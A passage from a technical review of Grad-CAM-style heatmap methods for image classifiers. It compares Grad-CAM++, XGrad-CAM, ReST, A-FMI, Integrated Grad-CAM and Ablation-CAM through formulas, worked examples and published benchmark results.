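| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

With gradients of 1, the formula removes much of the fading. With gradients of 0.01, the products are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02, within the range Lerma and Lucas observed, and the small objects fade almost as much as in Grad-CAM.

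To compare the heatmaps, Lerma and Lucas multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens the areas it doesn't highlight, and recorded the probability that VGG-16 then assigned to the correct class. They used the 4,219 images for which the network was originally more than 50% confident in that class. The figures below are geometric means of the ratio between two methods' probabilities.

| Comparison | Gradients of the raw score | Gradients of the probability |
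|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM⁺ to Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM⁺ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

With probabilities, the two methods are practically the same. With raw scores, which Grad-CAM normally uses, they are not quite equivalent. The ratio of their probabilities averages close to 1, but its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.41, so for an individual image one method's probability is often 1.5 times the other's. Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM still comes from dropping the negative gradients. Similarly, Chattopadhay and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs when they let negative gradients back in.

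Lerma and Lucas also object that the formula is numerically unstable, since the denominator can come close to zero. Across the dataset, the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. This instability matters only for layers whose activations can be negative. If the target layer ends in a ReLU, the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards those cells. In the remaining cells, where the gradient is positive, the coefficient lies between 0 and 1/2.

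Lerma and Lucas found that some software for Grad-CAM computes Grad-CAM⁺ instead, with no mention of the difference. Two papers that report results for "Grad-CAM" may therefore have used different methods.

### Where to apply the ReLU

Grad-CAM applies ReLU once, after adding up the weighted maps. Grad-CAM++ also applies it to the gradients before adding them up. Leaving out negative gradients can move the heatmap away from the right object, although one justification for doing so is that they come from places showing some other class, so leaving them out should keep the heatmap on the right object.

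Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog. One feature map responds to fur, with a value of 2 on both animals and a weight of 3 for "tiger cat". Another responds to a dog's muzzle, with a value of 2 on the dog only and a weight of −4. The weighted sum is 6 on the cat and 6 − 8 = −2 on the dog, so the final ReLU sets the dog's region to zero. If we drop the negative weight first, we lose the muzzle's evidence against "tiger cat", and the fur alone gives a sum of 6 on both animals.

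Experiments have found this problem. Fu and colleagues showed people heatmaps for 100 photographs with objects from two classes and asked which object was highlighted. People answered correctly about 31% of the time for Grad-CAM++, compared with 70–71% for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM. This test measures only plausibility, but the arithmetic above gives a reason to think the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps are also less faithful. Cai found that methods with an early ReLU highlighted both the cat and the dog whichever animal was the target, and even when the target was the orchid.

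The problem is hard to detect on photographs of single objects. When Fu and colleagues masked the brightest 20% of pixels, Grad-CAM++ produced the largest fall in confidence, 49.4% compared with 46.9% for Grad-CAM. They note that most images in the dataset contain one class of object, so a method could do well just by finding the foreground.

When Selvaraju and colleagues used the absolute values of the gradients, the localisation error fell slightly, from 59.7% to 58.2%. When they let only positive signals through each ReLU during backpropagation, it rose to 84.0%, and they concluded that negative gradients carry information that distinguishes the classes. However, this change is more drastic than dropping negative gradients at the target layer, because it affects every ReLU in the head.

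Cai gives a theoretical argument for applying ReLU only at the end. If the head is approximately linear, a cell's Shapley value is its gradient times its activation, summed over all the maps. The sign of this sum shows whether the cell raised or lowered the score, so the maps have to be summed before negative values are removed. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a heatmap should have a ReLU at all. Cai suggests that the map before ReLU may be the proper explanation, since it also shows evidence against the class.

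The final ReLU helps with localisation. When Selvaraju and colleagues removed it, their localisation error rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. Part of that rise may come from how they drew the bounding boxes, since rescaling a map with negative values can push cells above the cut-off even if they contributed nothing.

Grad-CAM's counterfactual explanations recover the evidence that ReLU removes by reversing the sign of every gradient and computing the heatmap again. This reverses the sign of the whole weighted sum, so the second heatmap shows exactly the cells that were negative in the first before ReLU. In the cat and dog example, it would highlight the dog as evidence against "tiger cat".

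### XGrad-CAM

Fu and colleagues wanted a reason for choosing one average of the gradients over another. They start from completeness and sensitivity, and look for the map weights that come closest to satisfying both. If $A_{\setminus k}$ is the target layer with map $k$ set to zero, the quantity to minimise is

$$\Big|S_c(A) - \sum_k\sum_{i,j}\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big| + \sum_k\Big|S_c(A) - S_c(A_{\setminus k}) - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big|$$

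The first term measures the failure of completeness, and the second adds up the failures of sensitivity over all the maps. Finding $S_c(A_{\setminus k})$ directly would take another run of the head for each map, as in Ablation-CAM. XGrad-CAM avoids this with an identity for networks whose only nonlinear operations are ReLU and max pooling:

$$S_c(A) = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + \varepsilon(A)$$

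This holds because each layer's output is its gradient times its input, plus a constant if the layer is linear. A ReLU fits this form because it either passes its input on unchanged, with a gradient of 1, or returns zero, with a gradient of 0. Max pooling does too, because it passes on one input and discards the others. Chaining the layers multiplies their gradients and leaves over the constants, each multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to the unit it was added to. These products sum to $\varepsilon(A)$.

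For example, let $S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3a - 1) + 5$ and $a = 2$. The ReLU's input is 5, so the score is 15. The gradient is 6, and multiplying it by $a$ gives $6 \times 2 = 12$. The remaining 3 comes from the constants, $2 \times (-1) + 5$.

Applying the identity to the full layer and to the layer without map $k$ gives

$$S_c(A) - S_c(A_{\setminus k}) = \sum_{i,j}G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + \zeta_k$$

where $\zeta_k$ collects the side effects of removing the map. Setting a map to zero can switch some of the head's ReLUs on or off, which changes the gradients of the other maps and the contribution of the constants. If Fu and colleagues ignore both $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta_k$, they can make every term of the objective zero by choosing weights such that $\alpha_k^c\sum A^k_{ij} = \sum G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$. Therefore

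$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\,G^k_{ij}$$

This weight is an average of the gradients in which each cell counts in proportion to its activation, so cells where the filter didn't respond have no effect. It reflects what would happen if the filter's existing responses all grew by the same small percentage, whereas Grad-CAM's weight reflects the effect of a slightly stronger response everywhere.

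In the 2×2 example, the weights become 0.8 and −0.2, and the cells of the weighted sum are 3.2, 0, −0.4 and −0.4. They add up to 2.4, which is the class score if the constants contribute nothing. Grad-CAM's cells add up to only 0.8. The new weights also fix the problem in Chattopadhay and colleagues' example, since all three maps get a weight of 1, and the weights would still be equal if the gradients were 0.01. At least in that example, XGrad-CAM does what Grad-CAM++ was designed to do, and its formula is simpler.

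XGrad-CAM comes close to meeting the two criteria only if the two ignored terms, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta_k$, are small. Fu and colleagues measured these terms on 1,000 images in the last layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, and report that on average they were "rather small". Their measurements of how far each method falls short of the criteria on VGG-16 are more informative. With XGrad-CAM's weights, the error in completeness is exactly $|\varepsilon|$ and the error in sensitivity for each map is exactly $|\zeta_k|$. The completeness error is the average gap of 5% mentioned earlier, and the sensitivity error averaged 0.008 units of score per map, compared with 0.030 for Grad-CAM.

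An error of 0.008 could matter for many of the less important maps. VGG-16 has 512 maps in this layer, so if the class score were 20, each map's average share would be about 0.04. The approximation seems good enough to make XGrad-CAM a clear improvement on Grad-CAM by these criteria, but not good enough to treat its weights as the true effects of removing each map.

Grad-CAM++ did far worse on both criteria, with average errors much greater than 1. The comparison is partly unfair because Grad-CAM++ sums the gradients instead of averaging them. On a 14×14 grid with coefficients near 1/2, this makes its weights about 98 times as large as Grad-CAM⁺'s, which affects the errors but not the displayed heatmap.

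XGrad-CAM did modestly better than Grad-CAM in the masking test, where the network's confidence fell by 49.1% with XGrad-CAM and 46.9% with Grad-CAM. People identified the highlighted class about equally often with both methods. XGrad-CAM gets each map's total nearly right, but like Grad-CAM, it spreads that total over the map in proportion to the activations.

### Why the methods agree on a ResNet

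In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, CAM's formula for the class score implies that the gradient $G^k_{ij}$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell of map $k$. Any average of identical numbers is that number, however we weight them. For Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM respectively,

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{w_k^c}{Z} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}, \qquad \sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\cdot\frac{w_k^c}{Z} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

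CAM's weight is $w_k^c$, so the three weighted sums differ only by the factor $Z$. Rescaling removes this factor, and after the same ReLU the heatmaps are identical. Fu and colleagues prove that Ablation-CAM also produces the same heatmap.

These methods therefore give the same result at the last layer of a standard ResNet, and an experiment that compares them there cannot distinguish them. Cai notes that most popular image classifiers, including ResNeXt, EfficientNet and MobileNet, now have global average pooling near the end. The choice of method matters for older networks such as VGG-16, or at earlier target layers.

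The result also weakens Fu and colleagues' evidence that the ignored terms are small. Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 end in global average pooling, so for them $\zeta_k$ is exactly zero and $\varepsilon$ is the linear layer's constant term. Their experiments therefore test the approximation only on AlexNet and the two VGG networks.

Grad-CAM++ doesn't join the agreement. For a positive $w_k^c$, its formula reduces to

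$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{2 + w_k^c\bar{A}^k}$$

where $\bar{A}^k$ is the map's mean, and for a negative $w_k^c$ the weight is zero. The product $w_k^c\bar{A}^k$ is exactly what the map added to the class score. So Grad-CAM++ ignores all the maps that counted against the class, and reduces the weight of the ones that contributed most. With 2,048 maps sharing the score, the reduction will usually be small, but there is no obvious reason to want it.

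The proof applies to the maps that enter the pooling, which people often loosely call the output of the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet, other operations come between the last convolution and the pooling, including a normalisation step and a ReLU. If someone selects the convolution itself in the software, the activations can be negative, the gradients are no longer constant across a map, and the methods differ.

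Cai tested both choices on ImageNet by multiplying each image by its heatmap and measuring how far the network's confidence fell (smaller is better). On ResNet-50, with maps taken from the convolution itself, the average fall was 17% for Grad-CAM and 40% for XGrad-CAM. On VGG-16, the fall for XGrad-CAM was 20% with the maps after the ReLU and 77% with the maps before it, slightly worse than the 75% for random map weights. This is probably because XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of the activations, which is close to zero when positive and negative activations nearly cancel, making the weight very large.

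### Scores before or after softmax

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the raw class score. Lerma and Lucas found that some software instead uses the probability after softmax, which can be easier when a third party supplies the model and the raw scores are hard to access. The two choices can give quite different heatmaps, and Cai proved how they are related.

Let $M_c = \sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k$ be the Grad-CAM map for class $c$ before ReLU, computed from the raw score. The probability $P_c$ depends on every class's score. Its derivative is $P_c(1 - P_c)$ with respect to $S_c$, and $-P_cP_{c'}$ with respect to the score of another class $c'$. Grad-CAM's weights are averages of gradients, so by the chain rule the map for the probability combines the maps for all the classes in the same proportions:

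$$M_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c(1-P_c)M_c - \sum_{c'\neq c}P_cP_{c'}M_{c'} = P_c\sum_{c'\neq c}P_{c'}\,(M_c - M_{c'})$$

The last step holds because the other classes' probabilities add up to $1 - P_c$. The same argument works for any method whose weights are linear in the gradients, including XGrad-CAM, but not for Grad-CAM++.

The map for the probability is therefore a sum of differences between the target class's map and the maps of the other classes, with the most probable of those classes weighted most heavily. It shows why the network scored the target above the other classes, so evidence that supports them all equally cancels out. Cai regards this as an advantage. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" based on the raw score also covered the dog, but the one based on the probability didn't.

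But the raw-score heatmap may still be right. If the dog's fur raised the score for "tiger cat", a faithful heatmap of that score should include the dog. The probability heatmap leaves the dog out because the dog raised the score for "boxer" even more. Each heatmap can be faithful to the output it describes, so the choice depends on which output the user wants to understand.

Taking gradients of the probability can fail when the network is very confident. Every term in the sum contains another class's probability, so the whole map shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 identified an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the heatmap failed to highlight the animal. Rescaling would restore the map in exact arithmetic, but networks commonly use 32-bit arithmetic, which can't distinguish such a probability from 1, so rounding loses information about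 the target.

To avoid this, Cai proposes taking the gradient of a combined score called ReST, short for Residual Softmax Target-Class:

$$U_c = S_c + \ln P_c, \qquad M_c^{\text{ReST}} = M_c + \sum_{c'\neq c}P_{c'}\,(M_c - M_{c'})$$

The extra $M_c$ keeps the map from vanishing. Suppose a network has only two classes, "tiger cat" and "boxer", and a photograph shows both animals on a sofa. The table gives possible values of each map for "tiger cat" and of the raw map for "boxer".

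| Place | Raw score | Raw score for "boxer" | Probability, $P_c = 0.6$ | ReST, $P_c = 0.6$ | ReST, $P_c = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 8 | 6.005 |
| Dog | 2 | 7 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.995 |
| Sofa | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At 60% confidence, the ReST heatmap removes the dog but keeps the sofa, which the heatmap for the probability loses. At 99.9% confidence, ReST is almost the same as the raw score, and the dog reappears in the heatmap. The amount of evidence for competing classes that ReST subtracts therefore depends on the network's confidence. This makes the heatmaps hard to compare between images, and it is unclear what they measure about the network.

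Cai's tests on ResNet-18 seem to favour ReST at first. When only the highlighted parts of the image remained, confidence fell by 19% on average with ReST, compared with 30% for the raw score and 33% for the probability. When those parts were removed, it fell by 52%, compared with 42% and 39%. (The ReST figures repeat those that Cai gives for another method, ShapleyCAM, but Grad-CAM's own results with ReST are within 0.2 points of them.)

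However, ReST's heatmaps were also larger, with an average brightness of 39% of the maximum, compared with 28% for the raw score and 29% for the probability. A larger heatmap keeps more of the image in the first test and removes more of it in the second, so it has an advantage in both even if it ranks the regions no better. On a combined measure that penalises large heatmaps, the raw score was slightly better, at 77.8, compared with 77.2 for ReST and 76.4 for the probability.

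## Map weights measured against a reference image

A gradient describes the effect of a slight change in a filter's response, but a measure of contribution must reflect the effect of the whole response, which can be very different. Zhang and colleagues' A-FMI therefore compares the photograph with a reference image, such as a black one, and bases the map weights on how much the network's values change between the two. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) instead averages over a series of images from the reference to the photograph.

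### Gradient saturation

Gradient saturation occurs when a feature has already raised the score as far as it can, so that the gradient at the current input is zero. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the function

$$F(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(-\alpha + 1) + 2)$$

$F$ rises from 1 at $\alpha = 0$ to 2 at $\alpha = 1$, then stays at 2. At $\alpha = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient-based method assigns $\alpha$ an attribution of 0, even though setting $\alpha$ to 0 would reduce $F$ to 1.

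Removing features one at a time can also miss saturation, just as it gives no credit to either of two equal features when the score is the larger of the two. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the similar example of an output equal to the sum of two inputs, capped at 1.

In an image classifier, saturation can come from the softmax, as in Cai's axolotl example, or from the ReLUs in the head. The clearest evidence concerns the softmax. In *RSI-Grad-CAM*, Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) computed Grad-CAM heatmaps from VGG-19's probabilities for 12,525 photographs that the network classified correctly. For photographs with a probability close to 1, the map values were so close to zero that the maps stayed almost blank even after rescaling, because the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid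 dividing by zero. They acknowledge that taking gradients of the raw score avoids this particular problem.

It is harder to tell how often the head's ReLUs cause saturation. A heatmap that covers only part of the object is weak evidence of it, because the network may have used only that part, as with the hen's head. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) still attributes such heatmaps to saturated activation functions. Its first remedy is to delete the heatmap's faintest pixels, which may remove noise but can't restore a region that the gradients missed.

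### How A-FMI computes its weights

A-FMI needs one more forward pass than Grad-CAM and a modified backward pass:

1. Run the reference image $x'$ through the network. Record the reference maps $A'^k$ at the target layer, and the input $z'$ and output $f(z')$ of every nonlinear unit in the head.
2. Do the same for the photograph $x$, which gives $A^k$, $z$ and $f(z)$.
3. Work backward from the class score using the chain rule. Linear layers keep their ordinary weights, but at each nonlinear unit the derivative $f'(z)$ gives way to the ratio

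$$\frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}$$

4. This produces a modified gradient $\tilde G^k_{ij}$ for every cell. Its mean over a map is that map's weight, which Zhang and colleagues call feature map importance, or FMI.
5. Multiply each map's difference from its reference map by the weight, and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{FMI}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\tilde G^k_{ij}, \qquad L^c = \sum_k \mathrm{FMI}_k\,(A^k - A'^k)$$

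For the function $F$, with 0 as the reference and 2 as the input, the calculation is as follows.

| | Reference, $\alpha = 0$ | Input, $\alpha = 2$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the inner ReLU | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Output of the inner ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Input to the outer ReLU | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output, $F$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The inner ReLU's output changed by half as much as its input, so its ratio is ½. The outer ReLU's ratio is 1. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the modified gradient is ½ × 1 = ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in $\alpha$ gives 1, which equals the increase in $F$.

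The credit doesn't cover the other half of the output, which was already there at the reference.

### The rule comes from DeepLIFT

The ratio in step 3 is the "rescale rule" of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method for attributing a network's output to its inputs. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with this rule is equivalent to multiplying each input's difference from its reference by a modified gradient of this form. A-FMI stops the backward pass at the target layer and then averages over each map.

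DeepLIFT satisfies completeness because no part of the change gets lost on the way back. At each nonlinear unit, the ratio times the change in input equals the change in output, and a linear layer's output changes by the weighted sum of the changes in its inputs. (The rescale rule covers only functions of a single input. Max pooling, which VGG-19 applies after its last convolutional layer, takes several inputs and needs a rule of its own.)

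The rule also avoids some sudden jumps in credit. Consider a unit that subtracts 10 from its input and then applies a ReLU. Its output is 0 at an input of 9.99 and 0.01 at an input of 10.01. Between these inputs, the product of gradient and input jumps from 0 to 10.01, whereas DeepLIFT's credit, with zero as the reference, rises only from 0 to 0.01. This could make A-FMI less prone than Grad-CAM to the discontinuities that worried Fu and colleagues, at least in heads like VGG's.

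However, the chain rule doesn't hold in general for ratios of finite changes, as it does for derivatives. The result can therefore depend on how the network breaks a function into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that have the same output for every input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

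At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are:

| | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Every pair adds up to 1, so completeness doesn't reveal the problem. A-FMI uses the same ratios within the head, so it can also give different weights to two heads that compute the same function. Integrated gradients avoids this by using only true gradients.

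Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a single-step approximation to integrated gradients, and found that the two methods' attributions were highly correlated on most of the tasks they tried. The exceptions were networks that multiply features together, which the heads of VGG and ResNet don't do. When a network computes the smaller of two features, DeepLIFT's rescale rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to the smaller one.

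### What the averaging loses

A-FMI doesn't inherit DeepLIFT's completeness, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as faithful to the network. If the rules for the head are complete, then crediting each cell separately would give

$$\sum_k\sum_{i,j}\tilde G^k_{ij}\,(A^k_{ij} - A'^k_{ij}) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

A-FMI replaces every $\tilde G^k_{ij}$ with its mean over the map. The sum of the heatmap then falls short of the change in score by

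$$\sum_k\sum_{i,j}(\tilde G^k_{ij} - \mathrm{FMI}_k)(A^k_{ij} - A'^k_{ij})$$

This is zero if the modified gradients are constant across each map. Otherwise it is zero only if the errors happen to cancel, which is unlikely when the modified gradient is largest in the cells where the filter responded most strongly.

The 2×2 example used for Grad-CAM shows how large the error can be. If its gradients are taken as the modified gradients and its reference maps are all zero, averaging reduces the heatmap's total from 2.4 to 0.8. The heatmap then leaves out two-thirds of the change in score, all of which the modified gradients accounted for before averaging.

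XGrad-CAM's solution would work here too. If each cell counted in proportion to its difference from the reference, the weight would be

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde G^k_{ij}\,(A^k_{ij} - A'^k_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}(A^k_{ij} - A'^k_{ij})}$$

and each map's total would be exactly right, unless positive and negative differences cancelled and made the denominator zero. LIFT-CAM, the method of *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), also uses DeepLIFT to score whole maps.

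### The evidence for A-FMI

Zhang and colleagues compared A-FMI with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs using an insertion test. The test adds pixels to an empty image in the order the heatmap ranks them, and a method scores well if the network soon recognises the picture.

| Network | Grad-CAM | A-FMI |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.5343 | 0.5908 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.6380 | 0.6513 |

A random ordering scored 0.0854, so both methods were far better than chance. The improvement was about four times as large on VGG-19 as on ResNet-50. This fits the idea that A-FMI repairs saturated gradients, because VGG-19's head contains ReLUs that can saturate and ResNet-50's doesn't.

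The modified gradient should not account for A-FMI's improvement on ResNet-50. Only global average pooling and one linear layer separate the feature maps from the raw score. Both are linear, so the modified gradient equals the ordinary gradient, $w_k^c/Z$, in every cell, and A-FMI's map weights are identical to Grad-CAM's. If both methods used the raw score and the same target layer, the improvement must come from how they build the heatmap. A-FMI subtracts the reference maps and omits Grad-CAM's final ReLU.

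The subtraction may affect an insertion test less than it seems to, because the test depends only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. If the weighted sum of the reference maps had the same value in every cell, subtracting it would shift the whole heatmap equally and leave the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking only where a black image's maps vary across the grid, for example near the edges, where the filters extend past the image border.

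Leaving out the ReLU could also affect the order in which the test adds areas. Grad-CAM sets every negative cell to zero, so the test adds those areas in arbitrary order, while A-FMI still ranks them from least to most negative. To separate these effects, we could give Grad-CAM the same subtraction, remove its ReLU, and repeat the comparison on VGG-19. The modified gradients probably account for much of the improvement on VGG-19, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

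A-FMI should still take little compute. The reference image is fixed, so its forward pass is run only once for a whole set of photographs. Each photograph then needs one forward pass and one partial backward pass, as in Grad-CAM, plus the arithmetic for the ratios.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their global faithfulness test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test, which matches an image's map weights to class averages, gave the right class for 86.9% of images.

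Zhang and colleagues used VGG-19 for ImageNet and a small convolutional network for MNIST, so the matches weren't automatic as they would have been in ResNet-50. But weights that ignored the image would still have scored highest. A score below 100% in these networks may simply mean that different images of a class activate different ReLUs in the head, which a faithful method ought to reflect.

A better test would compute the weights for a wrong class. If the weight vector for "dogsled" on a photograph of a teapot still matched the dogsled prototype, the match would reflect the class the experimenter chose rather than the evidence in the photograph.

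### Averaging along a path

Integrated Grad-CAM keeps ordinary gradients and computes them at many points. Sattarzadeh and colleagues start from a black image and brighten it in equal steps until it becomes the photograph. If $A^k(t)$ is a map at a fraction $t$ of the way along, and $G^k_{ij}(t)$ is the gradient there, the heatmap is

$$L^c = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\Big(\sum_{i,j}G^k_{ij}(t)\Big)\big(A^k(t) - A^k(0)\big)\Big)\,dt$$

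In effect, this is the average of the Grad-CAM heatmaps for a series of dimmed copies of the photograph, after subtracting the black image's maps. A feature whose gradient vanishes at full brightness may still have a gradient in the dimmer copies, so it can get some credit.

Integrated Grad-CAM can give a saturated feature too little credit. Suppose a map has one cell, whose value rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the image brightens, and the score $F$ rises with slope 1 until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by the total change in value, 2, which gives the correct credit of 1. Integrated Grad-CAM instead multiplies each gradient by the cell's value at that point on the path. Because the slope is nonzero only while the value is small, the credit is just 0.25. If another cell went from 0 to 2 with a constant slope of 0.5, it would also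 raise the score by 1, but its credit would be 0.5. The saturated feature therefore gets some credit, but only half as much as an equally important unsaturated one, so saturation still distorts the heatmap.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested the method on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They kept only the 15% of pixels with the highest values in each heatmap and recorded how the network's confidence changed.

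| Network | Measure | Grad-CAM | Integrated Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Average fall in confidence | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| VGG-16 | Images where confidence rose | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Average fall in confidence | 35.8% | 34.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Images where confidence rose | 36.6% | 36.8% |

The improvements are small, and the ResNet-50 result again makes it doubtful that better gradients caused them. If the network had its usual head and the gradients came from the raw score, the gradients were the same at every point on the path, so there was no saturation to correct. But the fall in confidence still shrank by 1.3 points on ResNet-50, almost as much as the 1.5 points on VGG-16. Most of the improvement may have come from averaging the feature maps over dimmed copies of the image, or from subtracting the black image's maps.

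With 20 steps, Integrated Grad-CAM took 54.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM. More steps made it slower without noticeably changing the heatmaps.

Lucas and colleagues compute the map weight itself as an integral. Their method, RSI-Grad-CAM, multiplies each gradient by the small change in the cell's activation since the previous step and adds up the products along the path. The total for a cell is its contribution to the change in score along that path, and the contributions of all cells in all maps add up to the whole change. But the method then averages the contributions over each map to get the map's weight, and multiplies that weight by the map's activations. The size of the activations therefore enters the heatmap twice, and the heatmap no longer adds up to the change in score. With ResNet-50's head, this would move the result away from CAM's exact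 attribution.

Lucas and colleagues multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured the network's confidence in the result. On VGG-19, Grad-CAM did best on this test at the last convolutional block. RSI-Grad-CAM's heatmaps had more of their total brightness inside the box around the object, but this measures localisation rather than faithfulness. RSI-Grad-CAM's clearest advantage was avoiding the blank heatmaps that Grad-CAM produced from saturated probabilities.

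In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) recommend raw scores for Grad-CAM and probabilities for methods that integrate along a path. They object to raw scores because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that amount depends on the image, two networks can return identical probabilities but have very different raw-score gradients. This objection matters only if the user wants to explain the probabilities.

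### Which reference image?

The choice of reference can decide whether a feature gets any credit. For $F$ at $\alpha = 2$, a reference of 0 gives a credit of 1, but a reference of 1 gives a credit of 0, because $F$ is already 2 at $\alpha = 1$. Both credits satisfy completeness, but they measure the change in $F$ from different references, and nothing in the network determines which reference to use.

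Zhang and colleagues tried black, white and random images as references for A-FMI, but they compared the heatmaps only by eye. Similar-looking heatmaps can still rank regions differently, so this comparison doesn't establish that the choice of reference is harmless.

Tests of pixel-level methods suggest that the choice of reference can matter a lot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three references on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, using the DiffID score (higher is better). The spectral method in the table follows a different path from the reference to the photograph, adding coarse structure before fine detail.

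| Reference | Integrated gradients | Spectral integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.304 | 0.314 |

Switching the reference image from black to a blurred photograph nearly doubled the score for integrated gradients. Black was the worst reference for one method and the best for the other, so a reference can't be judged separately from the path. These results may not carry over to map weights, which involve far fewer numbers and smoother heatmaps, but they suggest that a comparison by eye is inadequate.

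The reference image is usually black because a black image seems to contain no objects. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black reference for object recognition, and Sattarzadeh and colleagues follow them. But black pixels are also features, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. With a black reference, integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any pixel that is black in the photograph, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour.

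This problem affects A-FMI less because each cell of the target layer responds to a wide patch of the image, and a black cat has visible edges. A-FMI could still fail on large dark areas. In a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung can leave a dark region without the usual fine markings. If the filters respond to that region much as they do to a black image, the differences $A^k - A'^k$ will be close to zero there, and the heatmap will leave out evidence a radiologist would look for.

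Choosing a reference by its score alone, as Zhang and colleagues do, isn't enough either. Sundararajan and colleagues want the reference to contain no signal as well as score near zero. They note that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the reference, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

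Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose that a neutral reference should lie on the network's decision boundary, where it doesn't favour any class. They developed a search for a suitable boundary point for each input. The reference then depends on the network rather than on a human idea of emptiness, which seems right for a method meant to describe the network. But they tested the search only on synthetic data. Lucas and colleagues also object to neutrality as a criterion because many very different images can lie on the same boundary, and they expect that users would still need rules of thumb to choose among them.

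Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference based on what the user wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they use an all-black image because that is the actual background. For DNA sequences, they sometimes average the results over many shuffled versions of the sequence. Photographs have no such natural background, so averaging over several references is probably safer than relying on one. The choice is easier for someone checking whether a classifier uses a watermark, who can use the same photograph with the watermark painted out. The difference in score then measures the watermark's effect, as long as the painted patch doesn't introduce a new clue.

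## Map weights from switching maps off and from Shapley values

Gradients and DeepLIFT's ratios estimate how the score depends on a feature map. A more direct approach is to remove the map, or hide part of the image, and run the network again. This needs no gradients, so saturated gradients can't distort the result, but it usually takes hundreds of extra runs per image. Another problem, which gradients don't reveal, is that the effect of removing one map can depend on which other maps are still there.

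### Switching off one map at a time

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) proposed computing map weights by switching maps off, in response to criticism of gradient-based heatmaps. For each map $k$, the method sets every cell to zero, reruns the head, and records the drop in the class score, $S_c(A) - S_c(A_{\setminus k})$. The map's weight is this drop divided by a normaliser.

In the original definition, the normaliser is a measure of the map's size. Fu and colleagues note that in practice Desai and Ramaswamy used roughly the class score instead, so the weight was the fraction of the score that disappeared with the map. Fu and colleagues divide by the sum of the map's activations:

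$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c(A) - S_c(A_{\setminus k})}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{i,j}\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = S_c(A) - S_c(A_{\setminus k})$$

The second equation is the sensitivity criterion, so this version satisfies it exactly.

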